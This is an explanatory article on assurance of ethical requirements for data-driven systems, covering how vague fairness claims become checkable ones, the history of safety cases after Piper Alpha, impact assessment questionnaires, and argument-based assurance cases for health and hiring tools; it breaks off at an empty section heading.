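# Turning Ethical Requirements for Data-Driven Systems into Evidence That Can Be Checked

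## Why ethical principles need assurance

Assurance of ethical requirements means giving other people good reason to believe that a system has an ethical property, such as fairness, that its makers claim it has. It deals mainly with data-driven systems, whose outputs depend on patterns in data and which range from simple risk scores to large AI models. Organisations that build or use such systems often state that the systems are fair, accountable and respectful of the people they affect. Assurance methods turn those statements into specific claims and connect the claims to evidence, so that people outside the project can check them. The methods come partly from AI ethics and partly from safety engineering.

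"This system is fair" is a typical ethical claim, but nobody can check it as written. Suppose a hospital makes this claim about a score that selects discharged patients for a follow-up call. The claim doesn't specify the use, and the hospital may have built the score for adults leaving a surgical ward but may now apply it to children. It doesn't specify the affected groups, so a checker doesn't know whether to compare women with men, or older patients with younger ones. It also doesn't define fairness. The score could select the same share of women and men but miss more of the women who turn out to need a call, and whether that is fair depends on which comparison the hospital meant. Without a threshold, the claim is as compatible with a gap of twenty percentage points as with a gap of one.

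A checkable version would be that, when the surgical wards use the score to choose adults for follow-up calls, the share of patients in need whom it misses differs by no more than three percentage points between women and men. A patient may still object that this is the wrong idea of fairness, but the claim is now specific enough to dispute. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists much the same questions for anyone auditing a system for bias: what "fairness" means in this context, how to measure it, and what result is acceptable before the system goes into use. Safety engineers have had similar trouble with the word "safe". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) advised them to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe".

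### What assurance is, and what it is not

A principle is an ethical value expressed as a norm. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fairness, which becomes a principle when someone says that public institutions should uphold it. A requirement is a condition that a particular system or project must meet, stated definitely enough for someone to tell whether it does. The hospital's three-point limit is a requirement. Evidence is anything people have observed or recorded that bears on whether the requirement holds, including notes of interviews with patients and the minutes of the meeting that settled on three points, as well as test results.

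Assurance means using argument and evidence to give other people justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. The term came into technology from accountancy. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) define argument-based assurance as a process of using structured argument to assure another party that a claim about a system is warranted, given the available evidence. By this definition, a development team has not provided assurance if it has convinced only itself.

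Testing is only part of assurance. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes testing as generating data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions. Assurance also needs a claim about the system in actual use, and an argument for why the test data support that claim. If the hospital tests its score on last year's records, someone has to explain why the result should hold for next year's patients. According to the paper, claims and evidence without such an argument create only an appearance of assurance.

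Legal compliance and assurance overlap, but they are not the same. An organisation can use assurance to support a claim that it meets a legal duty, and the UK government counts compliance audits as an assurance technique. But the organisation's own principles may cover matters that the law does not, and on those matters even a perfect compliance record does not support the ethical claim. Burr and Leslie criticise work on machine learning assurance for concentrating on a few goals, such as safety and security, and therefore on what is necessary rather than what is best.

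People can trust a system for bad reasons. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a survey of ethics guidelines, found that many documents, especially from companies, recommend building public trust in AI, while a smaller number warn that trust may reduce scrutiny. Assurance can rightly lower trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, bases the level of assurance on the auditor's confidence in a conclusion, whatever that conclusion is, so an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

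### From principles to practice

The demand for assurance grew out of a surplus of ethical principles. Jobin and colleagues found 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Porter and colleagues date this wave of principles to between 2014 and 2019.

The documents agree more on vocabulary than on content. Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appears in all of them. Under justice, some documents recommend removing bias, while others recommend diversity, a right to challenge decisions or fair access to the benefits of AI. Some recommendations conflict, such as using larger and more diverse datasets, which might reduce bias, and letting individuals control their own data. On transparency, it was mainly data protection offices and non-profit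 organisations that proposed audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the guidelines did not fully connect their principles to requirements that anyone could act on.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explained why the gap might last. AI ethics had settled on principles close to those of medical ethics, but medicine also has things that AI development lacks: common aims and duties of loyalty to the patient, a professional history with its own norms, proven methods of translating principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Assurance can supply some of the missing methods and make it easier to hold people to account. It cannot give developers a common aim with the people their systems score, which is one reason disagreements about principles tend to return later as disagreements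 about the content of assurance claims.

Researchers responded by calling for AI ethics to move from the "what" to the "how". Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, built a typology of tools to help developers apply ethics at each stage of a machine-learning project. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed that companies audit their own systems before release for the risk of failing to meet their declared principles. The tools did not always reach the people who needed them. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, surveyed 54 AI practitioners, 91% of whom called ethical design very important. Only 13% had used ethical design specifications, though 28% said they would find them useful. About a fifth had access to a code of conduct, and 24% wanted one. The sample was small and recruited through social media and mailing lists,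 so the figures describe only the respondents. Among them, the shortage was greatest for the more practical resources. The paper also observes that few systems existed to check compliance with the many ethics guides.

Burr and Leslie defend principles against part of this criticism. They argue that principles are meant to start deliberation rather than finish it, so critics who call them too vague to be useful mistake their role. Respect for autonomy, for example, has different implications for a chatbot that helps to teach children than for one that helps to assess people with mental health disorders, and only discussion with experts and affected people can settle what it requires in each case. This defence is fair, but the critics still have a practical point, because nobody can check a system against a principle until someone has worked out what the principle requires of that system.

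The gap between ethical principles and practice has persisted despite the first tools meant to close it. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, still describes organisations as struggling to build ethical commitments into daily development, evaluation and release, although the studies it cites on this point date from 2021 to 2024.

### The safety case

Engineers in hazardous industries had long faced a similar demand to show that a claim was true. In Britain, an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 workers in 1974, and two years later an accident at Seveso in Italy released dioxin. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, traces the regulatory response through a European directive to British rules of 1984, which required operators of hazardous sites on land to file safety reports. The rules did not cover offshore oil and gas platforms.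 The paper *Safety cases* notes that the fuller idea of a safety case, a structured argument that an installation is acceptably safe, already had a history, particularly in the nuclear field.

On 6 July 1988, explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. New regulations that took effect on 31 May 1993 required operators to submit a safety case for each installation to the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator. After a transition period that ended on 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

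Barrell, who headed the regulator's offshore division, stressed that offshore safety cases went far beyond the rules on land. The older onshore reports only had to give certain information. An offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate and that the operator had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable, with the burden of proof on the operator. An organisation that publishes its AI principles falls short of even the onshore requirement, because onshore operators in 1984 had to supply facts about their own plants.

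Safety cases are widely used, but how well they work is less certain. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported better safety management, more confidence among workers and a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. However, the regulator was assessing its own regime, and it based the finding on risk on calculations in a limited number of the safety cases themselves. Outside researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies. Nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and most of the others gave more credit to Lord Cullen's report. Many managers found the process too bureaucratic. Sujan and colleagues (2016) described safety cases as accepted practice in such industries, but also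 cited critics who thought they encouraged box-ticking and studies that found little evidence of their value as a regulatory tool.

### A disorganised toolbox

Burr and Leslie brought the two histories together in 2021. By then developers had standard forms for documenting datasets and models, software for reducing bias, techniques for interpreting a model's outputs, and several kinds of audit. Burr and Leslie wrote that each could be valuable by itself, but that together they formed a "disorganised toolbox of practical mechanisms with little unifying purpose or direction". They also thought that many of the tools were used too late, since auditing a finished system cannot change the decision to build it. They thought the tools did not adequately account for what comes before any data, such as a history of discrimination that the data will record.

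Burr and Leslie acknowledge that earlier work had partly organised the available tools. Brundage and colleagues sorted the mechanisms in 2020 into institutional, software and hardware ones, and Ashmore and colleagues arranged methods by the project stage at which they produce evidence. Such lists help a team find a tool, but not work out what its result contributes to a particular claim, for example whether a bias measurement on old records shows that a hospital's score is fair to its present patients. Burr and Leslie therefore proposed ethical assurance, which extends the structured argument of the safety case to goals such as fairness and explainability, so that each piece of evidence has to support a stated claim. Porter and colleagues objected that existing tools tended to treat ethical demands one at a time, and they chose the same form of argument to reason about the demands together.

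The methods now in use fall into five main families.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Answers to fixed questions about the system's design, data and effects | A list of risks, sometimes with a score or risk level | Usually the project team |
| Impact assessment | Documents, workshops and discussions with developers and affected people | An account of likely benefits and harms, with planned remedies | The developer or user organisation, sometimes with outside assessors or a panel of affected people |
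| Assurance case | A claim about the system, and evidence from across the project | A structured argument that the system has a stated property in a stated context | The project team builds it; regulators, auditors and affected people can challenge it |
| Audit | Data, outputs or records, and stated criteria | Findings on how far the system or organisation meets the criteria | Internal auditors, an outside firm or a regulator |
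| Certification | Stated criteria, and results of tests, inspections or audits | A formal statement that the system, process or organisation meets the criteria | An independent body |

The boundaries between these families are loose. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) found no standard process for assessing the risks of AI and no common vocabulary. Who does the checking can also vary within a family. In Canada's compulsory assessment for public bodies, the project team judges the risks, while a process for England's health service brings in a panel of patients, doctors and nurses. The meaning of "audit" is especially inconsistent. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for those that also cover the development process, but it notes that other researchers use "audit" for both. An assurance case can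 also use the findings of an audit or an impact assessment as evidence, provided that its argument explains what those findings support.

More tools do not necessarily mean better checks. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) said that the quality of assurance services on sale was unclear and that the technical standards behind them were still developing. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

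Coverage is also uneven. In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that current practice looks mostly at harm to individuals and at harm from a system in use. It largely overlooks the earlier mining of minerals for chips, labelling of data by poorly paid workers and use of energy in training, so a system may be labelled "ethical" even though nobody has examined any of these. The principles already had this gap, as only 14 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected mention sustainability.

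## Finding the ethical risks with questionnaires and impact assessments

Before a team can write useful claims about a system, it needs to know which harms those claims should rule out. Teams usually look for them with a questionnaire or an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a structured study of how a data-driven system may affect people and society. Ayling and Chapman's *Putting AI ethics to work* traces the method to older practices, including the environmental impact assessments that many countries require by law for projects such as dams and roads, and the privacy impact assessments that emerged in the mid-1990s.

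### An assessment step by step

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), written mainly for officials who buy AI systems, covers the usual steps, which resemble those of ordinary risk management. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* divides risk management into identifying and assessing risks, treating them, monitoring them and reporting on them. The hospital score that selects discharged patients for a follow-up call can serve as an example.

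The team begins by describing the system and its use. UNESCO asks for the system's aim, its users and their level of competence, how widely the organisation will deploy it, and whether users can opt out of its output or challenge it. It also asks why the team prefers AI to a non-algorithmic option or a simpler method, so the hospital would have to explain why nurses shouldn't just call every patient over 75. The team then lists the parts that other people built, such as a pre-trained language model that may bring in biases from its training data. By the end of this step, the team has written a description of the system, its purpose and its limits, with a table of dependencies and their risks. If the hospital later uses the score on children, readers of the description can see that the use has changed.

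Next, the team identifies the affected parties. UNESCO asks which groups the system is most likely to affect, who needs it most and who has the least power to influence it. In the hospital, these would include the patients the score doesn't select, the relatives who look after them at home and the nurses who make the calls. The team also considers how its members' backgrounds may limit what they notice. It then plans whom to consult, when, and how far their views can change the project. The team records the list of affected groups and the engagement plan. Comparing the plan with notes from the consultations shows whether the team carried it out.

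The third step is to list the harms and rank them. UNESCO wants separate judgements of each harm's gravity, its scope (who suffers it and for how long), how far anyone could remedy it, and its likelihood. Benefits go in a separate table. Many risk assessments use a single score or a traffic-light colour instead, which is quicker but can hide differences between harms. Suppose the hospital rates gravity and likelihood from 1 to 4 and multiplies them. The death of a missed patient might rate 4 for gravity and 1 for likelihood, and an unnecessary call 1 for gravity and 4 for likelihood. Both harms score 4, although nobody can undo the first. The table of harms this step produces keeps that difference visible because each judgement has its own column.

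For each harm, the team then writes down how far existing safeguards reduce it and what else the team will do about it. UNESCO also asks in which extreme cases the organisation would stop the system at once, which cases would call for investigation and redress, and how long redress would take. The hospital might let any patient request a call, and commit to suspending the score if a monthly check finds that it misses far more women in need than men. The team records these decisions in a mitigation plan with stopping conditions. Under the UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), the plan would also name a senior person responsible for the project's risks.

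Monitoring starts once the system is in use. UNESCO recommends revisiting the assessment regularly because the answers may change. For example, if the surgical wards start sending patients home earlier, the hospital's original likelihood ratings may no longer be accurate. The UK government advises teams to compare outcomes between demographic groups, collect feedback, and record what they changed, why, and who was involved. This log is often the only evidence that the earlier records still describe the system.

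### Three instruments compared

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body, published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in 2020. It turns the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which range from human oversight to accountability, into questions for organisations that develop or use AI. One is whether the team has a procedure to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Another is whether it has a way to evaluate the environmental impact of developing and using the system. Many of the questions are about whether a procedure or method exists, so a team can truthfully answer "yes" without reporting any result. An online version produces a chart and recommendations from the answers.

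UNESCO's questions more often call for a finding. Under fairness, it asks whether the team has tested the algorithm with different groups, whether accuracy differed between them, and by how much. It also asks whether the tests covered people who belong to several groups at once, such as older women with a disability. Another person can check a number given in reply. UNESCO also starts with some screening questions. Its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics rules out social scoring and mass surveillance, and a team should establish that its project is neither before it continues.

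The UK framework, which the government updated in December 2025, has seven principles: transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability. Many of its questions are open-ended, such as who could gain or lose from the project, how the risks and benefits fall on different groups, and whether the risks outweigh the expected benefits. The suggested questions for suppliers are more specific, and include how accurate the system is and whether the supplier has tested its performance on relevant demographic groups.

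A new self-assessment tool accompanies the framework. Teams use it to record information and share what they learn with colleagues, and the government recommends keeping it with the other project documents. *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), the Government Digital Service post that launched both, reports feedback from more than 100 users across government. The feedback concerned how people use ethics guidance and what support they need, so it is evidence that the framework is usable rather than that it prevents harm. The Government Digital Service also planned an interactive version for April 2026.

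| Instrument | Who answers | Who sees the answers | What follows from a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | The organisation that develops or uses the system | The organisation, and anyone it chooses to show | Recommendations, which the organisation can ignore |
| UNESCO's assessment | The buying team, with suppliers answering what it cannot | The public, if the government body follows UNESCO's encouragement to publish | A prohibited use should end the project; other answers can lead to design changes, contract terms or a different supplier |
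| UK framework and self-assessment tool | The project team | Colleagues, and others if the team shares or publishes its records | The organisation's own governance process decides; legal duties on equality and data protection apply separately |

In all three cases the organisation that gives a bad answer also largely decides what to do about it. Some governments have attached more definite consequences to bad answers. Mark Say's article *GDS updates Data Ethics Framework* reports that the 2020 version of the UK framework had teams score their projects from one to five on each principle, and that a score of three or less could mean extra checks. The Australian Capital Territory Government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft* lets projects rated low risk proceed and sends those rated medium or high to an AI advisory group. This takes the decision on riskier projects away from the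 team. It also gives teams a reason to rate their risks as low to avoid the advisory group, so somebody outside the team needs to check at least some of the low ratings.

The United Arab Emirates government's *What is the self-assessment tool for?* advises against implementing a system that scores below a certain threshold. It adds that nobody will audit or check the answers for the time being, so a team can pass by overstating its performance.

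### Who the tools leave out

These instruments are a small part of what is available. Ayling and Chapman searched for AI ethics documents between May 2019 and December 2020 and found 169 published since 2016, all in English and free to read online. They discarded those that offered only principles or discussion, which left 39 practical tools. To compare these, they built a codebook from older practice in impact assessment and audit, with categories for who produced each tool, who would apply it, who would use its results, which techniques it contained, whether outsiders took part, and at what stage of a project it applied. They classed a tool as an impact assessment if it was for predicting effects and as an audit if it was for examining work already under way, whatever its makers called it.

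By this coding, 16 of the tools were impact assessments, 16 were audits and seven were technical or design tools. All 16 impact assessments contained a checklist or questionnaire, and ten contained a risk assessment. Techniques that are routine in other fields were rare. Five impact assessments had a process for public or stakeholder participation, and only one had a baseline study, which records conditions before a project so that people can measure the change. Without a baseline, the hospital could not tell whether its score had made follow-up care less equal or whether the wards had always called fewer women.

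The people applying the tools were mostly developers, product teams and quality assurance staff, and managers used the results. Only two of the 39 tools involved the system's users or customers in applying them. Ayling and Chapman also had a category called "voiceless", which covered the environment, marginalised groups, and workers in jobs such as mining and data labelling. Only three tools gave this category any role, and in two of those it only received the results. The omission goes back to some of the sources. A list of stakeholders from the European Commission's work on trustworthy AI left out users, customers and shareholders, and Ayling and Chapman added them when they adapted it.

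Outsiders could rarely check the answers either, since only five of the 39 tools had an external element, such as certification or a public register. (The paper once gives the total as 35.) Ayling and Chapman link the pattern to the lack of specific AI law at the time, which left the tools as voluntary self-regulation. Their counts depend on judgement because the tools used "audit" and "impact assessment" loosely, and they acknowledge that more coders would have made the coding more reliable.

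The sample ends in 2020, and newer instruments are better on participation. UNESCO asks for an engagement plan, and the UK government advises teams to involve the people most likely to be affected by a project in designing and testing it. But the project team still decides how much those people's views count.

### What happens after the workshop

Counting a tool's features can't show how people use it. *Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who had used the Data Ethics Canvas, a single page of questions about data sources, people, impacts and mitigations. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, published the canvas and recorded 3,525 downloads of it in 2024. The interviews took place between January and April 2025 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

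All the interviewees said that the Canvas had helped identify at least some ethical issues. Most used it in workshops, where they valued the discussion as much as the questions, partly because colleagues had to agree on what the problems were. One recalled that technical staff who had cared only about data and tools left the session thinking about ethics. Several thought that the short, colourful format drew in people who would have ignored a longer document. But nearly all the workshops involved only people from inside the organisation, so the exclusion that Ayling and Chapman found in the design of tools also occurred in their use.

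Follow-up was the main weakness. Several interviewees said that a workshop of one to three hours was too short to work out what to do next. People who ran workshops for other organisations often did not know whether anyone had acted on the results, and no interviewee described a formal evaluation of whether the tool had changed anything. One interviewee said that the Canvas identifies a potential harm but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". However, two people said that using the Canvas had stopped a project that was too risky, and others had added items to a risk register or sent an assessment to senior managers. Two had built their own versions with compulsory follow-up stages.

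The sample probably makes the Canvas look better than it is. Seven of the interviewees worked for the Open Data Institute, most were enthusiasts who had promoted the Canvas in their organisations, and all described past events from memory. Two of the researchers also worked part-time for the institute, though not on the Canvas. The complaints about follow-up are more credible because they came from people who liked the tool. But because of these biases, the study can't show how often the Canvas prevents harm.

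Governance tools can also cause harm themselves. In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined AI governance tools from governments and international organisations. The UK government's warning about metrics that could cause harm is based on this report. Kaye and Dixon define "governance tools" broadly, to include anything from practical guidance and questionnaires to software that measures bias. They found that some tools used measurement methods "off-label", meaning for purposes or in settings that do not suit them. For example, a limit on unequal selection rates designed for hiring may be a poor test for a system that selects which patients a hospital nurse should call.

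Scores add to the danger because they look easy to interpret. A manager who sees a good fairness rating may stop looking for problems, even if the rating comes from an unsuitable method. Kaye and Dixon concluded that tools which nobody has evaluated can create "a false sense of confidence". They recommend that publishers document what a tool is for, have others review it, look for conflicts of interest and check that it does what the policy behind it requires. These proposals are sensible, but Kaye and Dixon offer them as a starting point and say that evidence on which standards and methods work best is still missing.

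### Harms that happen before the system is used

Better follow-up would not help with harms that the questions never covered, such as the supply-chain harms that Thomas and colleagues found AI assurance largely overlooks. They propose borrowing methods that neighbouring industries already use for similar harms and applying them along the whole supply chain.

Ayling and Chapman's counts support the diagnosis, since none of the 16 impact assessments they examined included a life-cycle assessment, the standard technique for adding up a product's effects from raw material to waste. One user of the Data Ethics Canvas also complained that it had nothing on the environment, which the user called a major concern with AI models. But the gap has narrowed. ALTAI includes a question about environmental impact, and UNESCO counts everything from research to disassembly as part of a system's life cycle.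 The UK framework covers electricity, water, raw materials and electronic waste. It also lists software such as CodeCarbon, which estimates the carbon dioxide emitted by running a program.

Whether the remedy works depends on who has the information. If the hospital builds its score from a few items in its own records, it can estimate the energy used in training and operation itself, and the figure will probably be small. If it buys a version in which a large language model reads the discharge notes, it can still estimate some of the effects of running the model, but only the supplier knows how much energy the training took, and even the supplier may not know the conditions in the mines that supply minerals for its chips. The UK government tells teams to ask suppliers about energy, carbon and labour standards, and to consider a more transparent model if they cannot find the environmental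 information. This gives the hospital some influence when it has a choice of suppliers, but no way to verify the answers.

Assessments can also miss harm that is spread across many organisations. If thousands of organisations use the same language model, each is responsible for only a small share of the effects of training it. Each could reasonably rate that harm as minor, and no single assessment would show the total. The remedy therefore works better if someone assesses the shared model once, at the supplier, and gives the results to every buyer. That assessment would need an independent check, because the supplier has an interest in reporting a low figure.

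An assessment with verified figures may still leave out important effects because it concentrates on those that are easiest to measure. The UK government warns that carbon emissions can be easier to track than water use or effects on local communities. A team also needs some idea of how much energy or water use is acceptable for the benefit it expects. For the hospital, that means comparing the language model with the simpler score and with having nurses choose whom to call.

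## Turning a principle into a claim that can be checked

An impact assessment gives a team a list of harms and some principles those harms would violate. The next step is specification, which means defining what a principle requires of a particular system, in a particular use, for particular people. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, note that risk management frameworks can fail to give this detail.

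### What a principle can decide

Burr and Leslie treat a principle as a pro tanto reason, meaning it counts in favour of an action but other reasons can outweigh it. Respect for autonomy is a reason to let patients decide for themselves, but a clinician may have to restrict the freedom of someone with a severe mental health disorder. The clinician can still respect that person's autonomy during treatment, perhaps by offering a choice of medicines.

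This view of principles comes from bioethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, the philosophers on whom Burr and Leslie mainly draw, see principles as general guidelines that people adapt to specific tasks, rather than as firm directives. Transparency, for example, needs a narrower meaning in healthcare or criminal justice, where some information should stay confidential. A hospital could write that exception into its claim by promising to publish how often a system errs but not any patient's record. Or it could promise transparency without qualification and, when people complain, reply that privacy mattered more. The hospital might disclose the same things either way, but an outsider can tell a justified refusal from a broken promise only if the exception was written in advance.

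To find the right meaning of a principle, Burr and Leslie use reflective equilibrium, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. People compare the principle with their judgements about particular cases and revise one or the other until they fit. Suppose an emergency department starts from the principle that patients with the same symptoms and readings should get the same priority. A nurse objects that someone who has spent years in a dusty factory may be in more danger than an office worker with the same readings. If her colleagues agree, they can change the principle to equal priority for equal risk. They then have to test the new wording on other cases, such as a frail patient of 85 and a healthy student with the same temperature. Sometimes they will keep the principle and give up a judgement instead. The result is justified for now, but a new case may lead them to revise it.

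A group can reach such a fit and still be wrong, since the principles and judgements of people who share a prejudice may agree very well. Burr and Leslie partly answer this objection by requiring the deliberation to follow a rational and fair procedure. Who takes part also matters, because without the nurse the department would probably have kept its original principle.

### The triage tool

Burr and Leslie work through the example of a hypothetical tool that sorts patients as they arrive for care. A machine learning model uses each patient's symptoms and physiological measurements to estimate their risk of deteriorating, and the tool then offers guidance to the clinician. The team sees two ways the tool could make health outcomes less fair: it could sort patients in ways that disadvantage some groups, and it could sway the clinician's diagnosis and choice of treatment.

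The team also cares about explainability, because patients can't give informed consent to a recommendation that nobody can explain. The team could make explainability part of the case for fairness, make fairness part of the case for explainability, give both equal rank with some shared claims beneath them, or write two separate cases. Burr and Leslie put explainability under fairness to keep the example simple. But if explanations matter only as a means to fairness, a tool that gives everyone equally poor explanations might pass.

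The team's first draft of the goal claim is that using the tool "helps advance health equity". The team then added who uses it and where, so the improved claim is that its use by healthcare professionals in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity. Notes attached to the claim describe the algorithm and the setting and define equity, which keeps the claim short.

Nobody could yet test the improved version. "Can help" would be true of a tool that had helped one patient, and "advance" implies a comparison with how things were before. Equity might mean equal access to care, equally accurate scores, equal outcomes or priority for the worst off. A testable version needs a definition, a baseline and a threshold. The one below is purely illustrative, with invented figures, and does not come from Burr and Leslie:

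*When emergency staff use the tool to sort adult patients, the gap in missed deterioration between the most and the least deprived fifth of neighbourhoods falls from five percentage points in the year before to two or less in the first year of use, and the rate rises in neither group.*

To calculate the rate of missed deterioration, the team takes all patients who became critically ill within 24 hours and finds the share whom staff had sent to the ordinary queue. Suppose that before the tool the rate was 11% for patients from poorer areas and 6% for patients from richer areas. Rates of 8% and 6% with the tool would meet the claim. Rates of 11% and 10% would not, because the gap would have narrowed only through staff missing more patients from richer areas. The team should also say how many cases it needs before it judges the result, because in a group of 50 critically ill patients, one more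 missed patient raises the rate by two points.

A yearly figure comes too late to help patients whom staff have already missed, and the team can't use it to decide what to do in the meantime. The team therefore needs property claims for each stage of the project, which are narrower statements that support the goal claim.

During project design, a team may worry about diagnostic access bias. Some people have less access to health services than others, so the records may understate or overstate how common a disease is among them. The team could consult clinicians and social care workers who know the site that produced the data. In Burr and Leslie's example, the team then claims that a panel of experts independently assessed the dataset to ensure that the team had minimised the effect of bias before developing the model. "Minimised" is as vague as "fair", so a better claim would list the biases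 the panel looked for and state that no serious problem remained unresolved when development began.

During model development, the team has to report how well its data represent the patients while protecting their privacy. It might promise to publish error rates for every group of at least 100 patients and to merge smaller groups. Merging protects individuals but may hide the group for which the tool performs worst.

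Once the tool is in use, clinicians should be able to investigate and challenge the reasons for a score, to guard against missed patients and false alarms. The team could claim that staff can see the main reasons for every score and override the score without a manager's approval.

Some of these claims, such as the one about the panel, describe the project, and others describe the system. Burr and Leslie want both kinds because no single claim is enough to justify the goal. A panel may overlook a problem, and a clinician with the right to override a score may never use it. Working through the stages early also lets the team change its plans. If many local patients work in poor conditions and the model has no variable for that, the team can still collect better data, or abandon the tool if it concludes that the risks outweigh the benefits.

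### Deliberation with affected people

The triage team could write all these claims itself, but the people affected may have a different idea of equity. In *Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare*, Burr and Powell (2022) brought such people into the discussion of digital mental health technologies, which include well-being apps, chatbots and decision tools for psychiatrists.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance* describes the steps from principle to claim. Policy-makers, regulators, developers and researchers attended two workshops. At one, they named the values that mattered to them. The organisers avoided drawing attention to their own list of principles so as not to influence the answers. At the other, participants chose a goal and tried to build an assurance case for a tool that gives psychiatrists recommendations during a consultation. People who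 had used digital mental health technologies attended a separate workshop, online or in person, which the organisers ran with the McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity. These users discussed whether each claim by a fictional development team served an ethical value, whether it reassured them and what evidence they would expect to see.

All the groups emphasised fairness, but they understood it differently. The professionals linked it to access, unequal health outcomes, biased algorithms and who takes part in design. The users also brought up class and disability, asked how software would handle slang and regional words, and worried that face-to-face care might become harder to get. A team that defined fairness as equal accuracy would miss that last concern, because an app can be equally accurate for all its users while the local clinic closes.

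The professionals split into two groups, and neither finished its assurance case. One group worked on fair outcomes for patients, especially people whom existing services serve poorly. The other worked on supporting psychiatrists' professional judgement, because it feared that junior psychiatrists in particular might find it hard to contest the tool's recommendations. This group suggested mentoring by a senior colleague and a positive self-evaluation by the psychiatrist as evidence that the team had dealt with this risk. The self-evaluation would be weak evidence, because a psychiatrist who has come to depend on the tool may not notice. The cases were incomplete partly because the groups lacked time and were unfamiliar with the method, but the Alan Turing Institute thought the difficulty of reconciling so many perspectives would be harder to overcome.

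The workshops contributed to a reusable template for fairness, which The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* sets out. Its four main property claims cover bias mitigation, non-exclusion, non-discrimination and equitable impact. Non-exclusion, for example, means that a public health service should not leave some patients with an inferior option because they can't use the better technology. The template calls for methods open enough for stakeholders to judge whether the team has covered the biases that concern them, rather than listing every bias a team must consider. This makes it adaptable, but each project still has to supply its own definitions and thresholds.

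In a survey after the second workshop, 13 of 15 respondents agreed that the method would help identify ethical risks. One developer objected that it was so open-ended that it was hard to know what to include, or to compare different manufacturers' cases. The sample was small and contained only professionals, and Burr and Powell do not present their findings as generalisable. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* also acknowledges that the method may take significant time and organisational capacity.

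### User requirements and hazard analysis

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) begins with what users require and what could go wrong. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method in which a loss is an outcome that stakeholders cannot accept and a hazard is a state that has not yet caused a loss but could. The team identifies the stakeholders and maps how they depend on one another, breaks their goals down into functions, analyzes the hazards, and then builds the assurance case.

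Their worked example is transparency. One loss is that the system can no longer explain its choices in a way that all users understand, and one hazard that could cause this loss is a wrong explanation. The team then asks what could lead to a wrong explanation. The system may use the wrong explanation method or settings, the data may be unsuitable, or documentation may be missing. The team uses these causes to derive a constraint (the system must not give a wrong explanation), followed by design recommendations and requirements. Each requirement comes with a way to verify it. For instance, the data for evaluating explanations should resemble the data the system receives in use, and the team checks this with black-box testing, which examines a system's behaviour without looking inside it.

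A reviewer can trace every requirement back to the loss it should prevent. However, the final requirements are weaker than the constraint. The system must display an explanation and its faithfulness (how well the explanation reflects what drove the output), confirm that the evaluation data are suitable, and document the methods. A system could do all of this and still show a wrong explanation next to a low faithfulness score. Zhou and Chen also want the system to produce a new explanation when users are not satisfied with the first one's faithfulness, but a persuasive wrong explanation can satisfy them.

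The case study is a system that shortlists job applicants. The user requirements include freedom from gender bias and transparent decisions. The supplier answers questions on topics such as privacy and tests the system's explanations and the fairness of its data and model. An ethics validator comments on each answer, and a regulator checks for violations of the rules. The platform marks accepted answers green and the others red, and the supplier keeps revising until both reviewers are satisfied. The process ends with a report.

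Zhou and Chen give no test results for the shortlisting system, so the case shows how the process runs but not whether it makes recruitment fairer. They also don't take the requirement on gender bias through the hazard analysis, and it stays as vague as the hospital's "this system is fair". The seven stakeholder groups don't include job applicants. "Users" are people who rely on the AI to inform their decisions, which here means recruiters. An applicant could at most read the assurance case as a member of the public. A recruiter may be content with a ranking that saves time, but a rejected applicant may want to know why and have a chance to correct a mistake. The method would work better if the list of unacceptable losses came from applicants as well as recruiters.

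### A general catalogue of requirements

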